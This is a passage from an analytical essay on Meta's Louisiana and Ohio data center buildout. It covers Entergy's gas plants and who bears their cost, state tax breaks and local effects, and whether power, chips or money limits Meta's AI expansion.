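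All ten plants would supply about 7.5 GW, and Fortune reports that they would increase Louisiana's generating capacity by more than 30%. Meta has also agreed to fund up to 2.5 GW of renewable energy. If this were all solar, it would average only about 0.6 GW over a year, so gas would still supply most of the electricity.

Meta's demand will start rising before the first plants are ready. Entergy has therefore applied to buy power from other suppliers for this period, according to the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *LPSC B&E Open Session* (2026).

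The commission had not ruled on the seven plants by early December. It is handling the case under its Lightning Initiative, a fast track that waives competitive bidding. Hawkins (2026) reports in *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* that a vote is due on 16 December, but opponents have asked a judge to stop it. They argue that the commission adopted the fast track without telling the public.

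Entergy's closeness to the commission has not helped its case with opponents. Hawkins (2026) found in *Tracked changes* that Hand had twice written or suggested changes to commissioners' motions, including one that supported Meta. A utility can reasonably propose wording to a regulator, but the public should be able to see when it has done so.

### Who pays if Meta leaves

Under the proposed contract, Meta would make an upfront payment to cover Entergy's financing costs during construction. It would then pay a minimum monthly charge for 20 years. The charge is intended to cover the new plants' fixed costs, including capital, Entergy's profit, fixed maintenance, taxes and insurance. Meta would owe it even if it used far less electricity than planned, which would substantially protect Entergy's other customers.

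The minimum does not cover fuel or major turbine maintenance. Entergy would recover these costs through a separate charge to its customers generally. If Meta used less power, the plants could burn less gas, but Entergy would still have to pay for the pipeline capacity it had reserved. Entergy would also fund the St. Landry line, and utilities normally recover such spending from all their customers. In *Louisiana Regulators Try to Shut Public Out of Data Center Policymaking*, the Union of Concerned Scientists similarly argued that other customers were subsidizing operating and transmission costs under the first deal.

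Phillip May, Entergy Louisiana's chief executive, says that Meta will pay the full cost of the infrastructure it needs during the 20 years, and that other customers' bills will be lower than they otherwise would have been. Entergy expects the second deal to save those customers more than $2 billion over that time, on top of $650 million from the first. Meta also says it pays its full energy costs, according to Quartz (2026).

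Spread evenly over 1.1 million customers, $2 billion would be about $7.60 a month each. Burgess points out that households may get less, depending on how Entergy divides the benefit between homes and industry. He adds that Entergy did not test how its estimate would change if Meta's demand, construction costs or fuel prices differed from the forecast. The overrun on one of the first plants suggests his concern about construction costs is justified.

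Even a modest increase elsewhere could cancel the saving. Entergy wants to buy an existing power plant in Texas, and a consultant estimated that this could add $8 or more to the average bill, according to Axios' *Report questions Entergy's Meta rate promise* (2026). Entergy Louisiana (2026) denies that any single customer is behind the purchase, and points out that its 2023 plan, which predates Meta's announcement, already forecast a shortage from 2027. Meta's demand could still make that shortage worse.

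The largest risk comes when the contract ends. Hand told commissioners that if Meta left after 15 years, other customers would take over the first three plants with half the cost already paid. About $1.6 billion would remain, based on the original estimate. He argued that these customers would need the plants anyway, because about 27,000 MW of gas-fired capacity in the wider region would be at least 30 years old by 2041.

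This argument is reasonable for 2,262 MW but weaker for ten plants, most of them bought at a much higher price. Entergy proposes to spread the cost of the Pointe Coupee units over 32 years, but Meta's contract lasts 20. If the cost were spread equally across those years, about $2.2 billion would remain unpaid when the contract ended.

Meta might also leave early. Entergy could then keep plants as "retained generators", which Burgess warns could shift their remaining cost from Entergy's shareholders to other customers. He wants the commission to keep such plants out of general rates until the original 20 years are over, and to require collateral worth at least half of the plants' remaining value. He also recommends approving only Richland units 1 and 2 for now. These measures would not stop Entergy from serving Meta, though a slower approval could delay the expansion.

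Landry's answer is a new state framework meant to protect existing customers from the costs of very large projects. But according to S&P Global, most states, including those Entergy serves, had not yet established effective safeguards by mid-2026. For now, customers' protection depends mainly on the contract and on how closely the commission examines it.

In July 2026 an administrative law judge at the Louisiana Public Service Commission ordered Meta to hand over documents supporting its figures for investment, permanent jobs and electricity demand. WRKF's *Louisiana PSC kills ruling* (McEwen, 2026) reports that Meta argued the documents were irrelevant to the decision and could expose proprietary information, and that the commissioners overturned the order by three votes to one on 12 August.

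Lewis had objected that "speed cannot only be used when it values Entergy and Meta", according to a transcript from the Louisiana Public Service Commission (2026). His complaint seems fair. The case for seven plants depends on Entergy's forecast of Meta's demand, which is based on figures that Meta supplied. The commission could have received details of Meta's technology in confidence, as it already does with parts of Entergy's application, even if Meta has good reasons to keep them from competitors.

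### Jobs, taxes and rents

The project has plenty of local support. Commissioner Foster Campbell, a Democrat who represents the area, said he was "for it 1,000%" because young people in some nearby parishes have to move away to find work. Meta now promises about 1,000 permanent jobs, up from 500 in 2025, and 7,500 construction jobs at the peak. Louisiana Economic Development expects another 1,900 jobs at other employers. The permanent jobs are a forecast, however, and Muller (2025) noted in *Entergy Louisiana gains regulatory approval for massive Meta power project* that nothing guaranteed the original 500.

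Meta has already awarded more than $1.6 billion in contracts to local companies, according to Rachel Peterson, its vice president of data centers and usual spokesperson for the project. Sales taxes during construction have paid for record supplements to teachers' salaries. Meta has also promised more than $1 billion for roads, water and wastewater systems, and $5 million for a community college, according to Axios' *Meta confirms expansion of $50B data center* (2026). It will give another $215 million to Entergy's programs for bill assistance and home energy efficiency.

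In return, the state gives up tax revenue under a 2024 law that exempts data center equipment from state and local sales tax for 20 years, with a possible ten-year extension. To qualify, a company must invest at least $200 million and create at least 50 permanent jobs by mid-2029, so Meta could fall far short of the promised 1,000 permanent jobs and keep the exemption. The Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Commission rules Meta can withhold critical data center information* puts the tax breaks at $3.3 billion, or $3.3 million for each promised job.

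That figure may be too low for the full project. If Meta spent $35 billion per gigawatt on Nvidia hardware, the state's 5% sales tax on 5 GW would come to nearly $9 billion, not counting local tax or tax on replacement chips. Louisiana would not necessarily have collected this money without the exemption, since Meta could have built in one of the many other states that offer one.

Tenants in Richland Parish have reported rising rents and evictions as construction workers compete for housing. The parish has about 20,000 people, so 7,500 construction workers would equal more than a third of its population. Homeowners and landlords can gain from this demand, but a family that loses its home during construction may have left the parish by the time the permanent jobs arrive.

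## Zuckerberg's claim that energy limits AI, and the rival limits

In April 2024, before Meta had announced either site, Patel asked Zuckerberg in the podcast interview *Mark Zuckerberg* what AI would look like without bottlenecks. Zuckerberg replied that there would be different bottlenecks. He said the GPU shortage was easing and companies would at some point ask whether more spending was worth it, but he expected them to run into energy limits first. New power plants and transmission lines take years because they need regulators' approval and the lines often cross other people's land.

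Patel asked whether this was a money problem that a trillion dollars would fix. Zuckerberg answered, "I think it's time." He said that a big data center at the time was about 150 MW and that nobody had yet built a 1 GW one.

DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, presented the interview as confirmation that energy had become the largest bottleneck. This slightly overstates Zuckerberg's answer, which was mostly a forecast, though he added that Meta would probably already be building larger clusters if it could get the power.

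When Zuckerberg spoke to Patel again in April 2025, he named energy as one of several constraints. He said a gigawatt-scale cluster takes time because Nvidia has to stabilize each new generation of its systems and the builder has to arrange networking, buildings, permits and power.

On earnings calls since then, he has mostly talked about compute. In his opening remarks on Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he argued for building capacity early and did not mention energy. In January, on Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), he promised long-term investments in "silicon and energy". In July, on Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), he said there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand".

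In October he set a target of making Muse, Meta's new personal agent, ten times as compute-efficient within a year, according to an abridged Chinese translation of the earnings call in 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026). The article adds that Meta has not yet launched Muse worldwide because it uses so much compute.

Zuckerberg no longer names energy first. This doesn't mean he has changed his mind, because a shortage of compute can come from a lack of chips, power or buildings.

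### What a binding constraint would look like

A binding constraint is the one input that limits output, so adding more of any other input would not help. The number of GPUs a cluster can run is the smallest of three numbers: the GPUs delivered, the GPUs that fit in finished halls, and the available power divided by the power each GPU needs.

Suppose a site has 500 MW of power, 350,000 GPUs and room for 400,000, and each GPU needs 1.8 kW. The site can power only about 278,000 GPUs. Buying 10,000 more would add no computing capacity, but an extra 18 MW would let the site run 10,000 of its idle ones.

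If power is the limit, companies should have chips they can't run for lack of electricity, and they should pay extra to get it sooner. If chips are the limit, data halls that already have power should stand empty. Money can buy more of every input, so companies that run short of it should scale back their plans.

Idle equipment is an imperfect test of what limits AI, because a company that knows its power will be late can delay its chip orders. The things a company will pay extra for and secure first may be better evidence.

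### Power and permission

New Albany fits the first prediction well. At the end of August 2026, finished tents there were waiting for a gas plant, and Meta had already accepted less efficient generators to save time. But the satellite and drone images do not show whether the tents held GPUs, and Meta could have sent the chips elsewhere.

The price of electricity matters much less than when it arrives. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a gigawatt used continuously for a year costs about $530 million. Nvidia's chief executive estimates that the Nvidia hardware it powers costs about $35 billion, which is roughly $580 million a month when spread over five years. Paying double for electricity for a year would therefore cost Meta slightly less than leaving the hardware idle for a month. This supports Zuckerberg's answer to Patel that the problem is time.

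Zuckerberg was less accurate about permits, at least at these two sites. Ohio approved the first gas plant about three months after the first filing, and construction took another 14 months. Louisiana's commission approved Hyperion's first three plants in under ten months, and Entergy was still building them 15 months later. But Meta got its quick approval in Ohio by staying off the grid, so regulation still shaped what it built.

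Local opposition may slow future sites more than it slows Prometheus and Hyperion. By CNBC's count, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers on 3 November 2026, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. If such votes spread, a shortage of towns willing to host data centers could become the main limit on Meta's expansion.

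Meta's nuclear agreements of January 2026 are its largest bet on scarce power. They cover up to 6.6 GW by 2035.

| Supplier | Source | Capacity | Planned delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vistra | Two existing plants in Ohio | 2,176 MW | From late 2026 |
| Vistra | Upgrades at three plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania | 433 MW | 2031 to 2034 |
| Oklo | New reactors in Pike County, Ohio | 1,200 MW | 2030 to 2034 |
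| TerraPower | Two new reactors | 690 MW | From 2032 |
| TerraPower | Rights to power from up to six more | 2,100 MW | By 2035 |

Only the power in the first row is due before 2030. Meta's purchase may help keep those two plants open, but it adds no new electricity. The other 4.4 GW would arrive no earlier than about September 2031, when Hyperion's demand is due to reach its full contracted level. Neither Oklo nor TerraPower had a commercial reactor running when it signed, so these dates could easily slip.

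The agreements are therefore poor evidence that power limits Meta now, but they suggest that Meta expects it to be scarce in the 2030s. Susan Li, the finance chief, said on the July call that for 2028 and beyond, Meta wants to have land and power in place and decide later about chips and other large purchases. A company would naturally start with the input that takes longest to obtain, even if another turned out to be scarcer.

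### Chips and memory

In April 2026 Meta raised its capital expenditure forecast for the year from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion. On Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said most of the increase came from component costs, "particularly memory pricing". Li attributed a smaller part to extra data center costs. If higher prices made up more than half of the $10 billion increase, Meta expected to pay more than $5 billion extra for equipment it had already planned to buy.

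Rising prices are consistent with memory and chip makers being unable to keep up with demand across the industry. Meta has responded by using more suppliers. Zuckerberg said the company was deploying more than 1 GW of its own chips, developed with Broadcom, and significant numbers of AMD chips alongside Nvidia's.

Still, there is no sign that either site has powered halls that are empty for lack of chips, and the buildings at New Albany did not yet have the power they needed. The chip shortage has mainly raised the cost of Meta's expansion, while the power shortage has delayed part of it.

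Meta is also renting computing capacity from cloud companies. These deals and its agreements to buy equipment added $107 billion to its contractual commitments in the first quarter of 2026. Cloud companies supply the building and electricity along with the GPUs, so this spending is evidence of a general shortage but does little to identify which input is causing it.

In January Li expected Meta to remain short of capacity through much of 2026, until more of its own facilities opened late in the year. In April she admitted the company had kept underestimating its needs. By July she said Meta was supply constrained for the foreseeable future and could use more compute profitably even in its existing business.

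### Money

Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, has fallen sharply. The table, in billions of dollars, combines figures from Meta's earnings calls with latest-quarter figures from *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) and 东方财富网.

| Quarter | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Cash and securities | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 19.4 | 10.6 | 44.4 | 28.8 |
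| Q4 2025 | 22.1 | 14.1 | 81.6 | 58.7 |
| Q1 2026 | 19.8 | 12.4 | 81.2 | 58.7 |
| Q2 2026 | 31.1 | 0.8 | 90.3 | 83.7 |
| Q3 2026 | 34.9 | −2.1 | 82.4 | 83.7 |

Free cash flow will probably be much worse next quarter. Meta spent about $86 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and now forecasts $135–145 billion for the year, which leaves $49–59 billion for the last three months. Its operations produced about $33 billion of cash in the third quarter. If they produce the same amount in the fourth, free cash flow would be between −$16 billion and −$26 billion, which would more than cancel the $11 billion Meta had built up earlier in the year. In January, Li had expected the business to generate enough cash to pay for its infrastructure in 2026.

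Meta also has large legal bills. It agreed to pay US states about $18 billion over the next decade in a settlement over young people's safety, and it plans to appeal a New Mexico judge's order to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. According to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026), Li warned of further legal risks. The rating agency S&P has a negative outlook on Meta's credit, which by S&P's definition means at least a one-in-three chance of a downgrade, generally within two years.

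Yet Meta has not scaled back its plans. Between January and October it raised the low end of its 2026 spending forecast three times, from $115 billion to $135 billion, while its free cash flow turned negative. It has saved money elsewhere by cutting about 8,000 jobs, halting share buybacks and moving investment away from virtual reality. It has also brought in outside investors, first Blue Owl for Hyperion and then, in July, BlackRock for a 1 GW data center in El Paso, Texas.

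Money is clearly tight, but the shortage has affected other parts of the company before the data centers. This could change in 2027 if lenders become more cautious, especially while lawsuits hold up the non-voting shares Meta could issue to raise cash.

Zuckerberg's pledge to spend at least $600 billion in the United States by 2028 is a poor guide to how much Meta will build. He gave the figure at a White House dinner in September 2025, and a microphone then caught him telling President Trump that he hadn't been sure which number to use. Meta later repeated it as a formal commitment. Li has said the figure covers all of Meta's American investment and operations, including hiring. Meta's capital expenditure is about $140 billion in 2026 alone, so the company could probably reach $600 billion without spending faster.

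### The argument for building early

Zuckerberg's reasoning goes back to a time when, he told Patel, Meta had too few GPUs to catch up with TikTok in recommending short videos. He decided to order twice as many as that task required, because he expected that something he could not yet foresee would need the rest. The extra chips turned out to be useful for large language models. He added that the decision "came from being behind" and that most of his good decisions had followed a mistake.

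Zuckerberg explained his reasoning more fully in October 2025. He argued that nobody knows whether superintelligence will take a few years or much longer, so Meta should prepare for the earliest plausible date. If it comes later, the company can use the extra capacity to improve its apps and advertising. At worst, he said, Meta would build more slowly for a while, until it needed all the capacity it already had. This reasoning explains why, a month earlier, he treated misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars as the smaller risk.

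Operations researchers study the same choice as the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. If each missing unit costs *s* and each surplus unit costs *e*, the best order is large enough to meet demand with probability *s* / (*s* + *e*). If a missing gigawatt costs Meta three times as much as a surplus one, Meta should build enough to have a 75% chance of meeting demand. If the costs are equal, it should build enough for a 50% chance.

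Zuckerberg's case therefore depends on a surplus being cheap, and its cost varies by input. Land, buildings and grid connections stay useful for decades, but GPUs lose much of their value within about five years. Nvidia's hardware makes up more than half the cost of a gigawatt, so if Meta secures sites early and buys chips late, it can delay most of the spending until it knows more about demand. This makes Li's plan for 2028 easier to defend than Zuckerberg's broader argument.

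In July 2026, Zuckerberg offered new evidence that excess computing capacity would cost Meta little. He said Meta was getting many offers for its compute at a significant premium over what it had paid. When an analyst asked why the company was also buying compute from others, he answered that demand exceeded supply everywhere, and that it would be foolish to sell all the capacity for a quick profit when Meta could earn more by selling AI services that run on it.

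He did not disclose the buyers, the price, the amount of compute or the length of the contracts. Part of the premium may reflect the rise in component prices since Meta bought its machines. The offers still suggest that Meta had not overbuilt by mid-2026. They also mean that when Meta uses a GPU for research, it gives up the profit it could have made by renting it out.

### What investors object to

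Investors can reply that Zuckerberg's fallback would fail when he needed it. Meta would have a large surplus mainly if demand for AI fell short of expectations, and its competitors would then have one too. Gerut reports that Melissa Otto of S&P Global's Visible Alpha expects the technology industry's capital expenditure to rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion in 2027. With so much equipment and too few users, rental prices could fall far below cost. Slowing construction would reduce future spending but would not recover money already spent on chips.

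They can also question whether Meta's profits so far justify the spending on superintelligence. Zuckerberg points to advertising revenue, which grew 26% in the third quarter of 2026, but specialized advertising models seem to have produced much of that growth. In July Li reported that improvements to these models had raised ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3%, while early pilots that used large language models to understand users' preferences had raised one measure of conversions on Instagram by 1%. Meta could presumably have achieved much of this growth without training a frontier model.

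Zuckerberg has given investors few milestones to judge him by. Asked in April what signs of a healthy return he was watching, he named model quality, product growth and then revenue. He also said Meta did not have a very precise plan for how each product would grow. Gerut (2026), in *Meta just bumped its 2026 capex forecast*, wrote that investors "flinched" at the higher spending that day.

Zuckerberg replies that Meta has always built products for billions of people first and made money from them later. He also argues that Meta needs its own models because it can't rely on other companies to keep supplying theirs, and that general models will improve its advertising as well as its new products. He told investors in July that he understood this was a big bet.

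Muse is the first real test of that reply. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set it up in its first six weeks, and about a quarter of them use it on any given day, according to 东方财富网. That is roughly 2.5 million daily users, compared with 3.64 billion for Meta's apps as a whole. Investors seemed encouraged, and Meta's shares rose more than 5% after the October results despite the negative free cash flow. Zuckerberg expects Muse to become highly profitable within several years if its computing costs keep falling quickly. Most people will use it for free, with merchants paying a commission on users' purchases.
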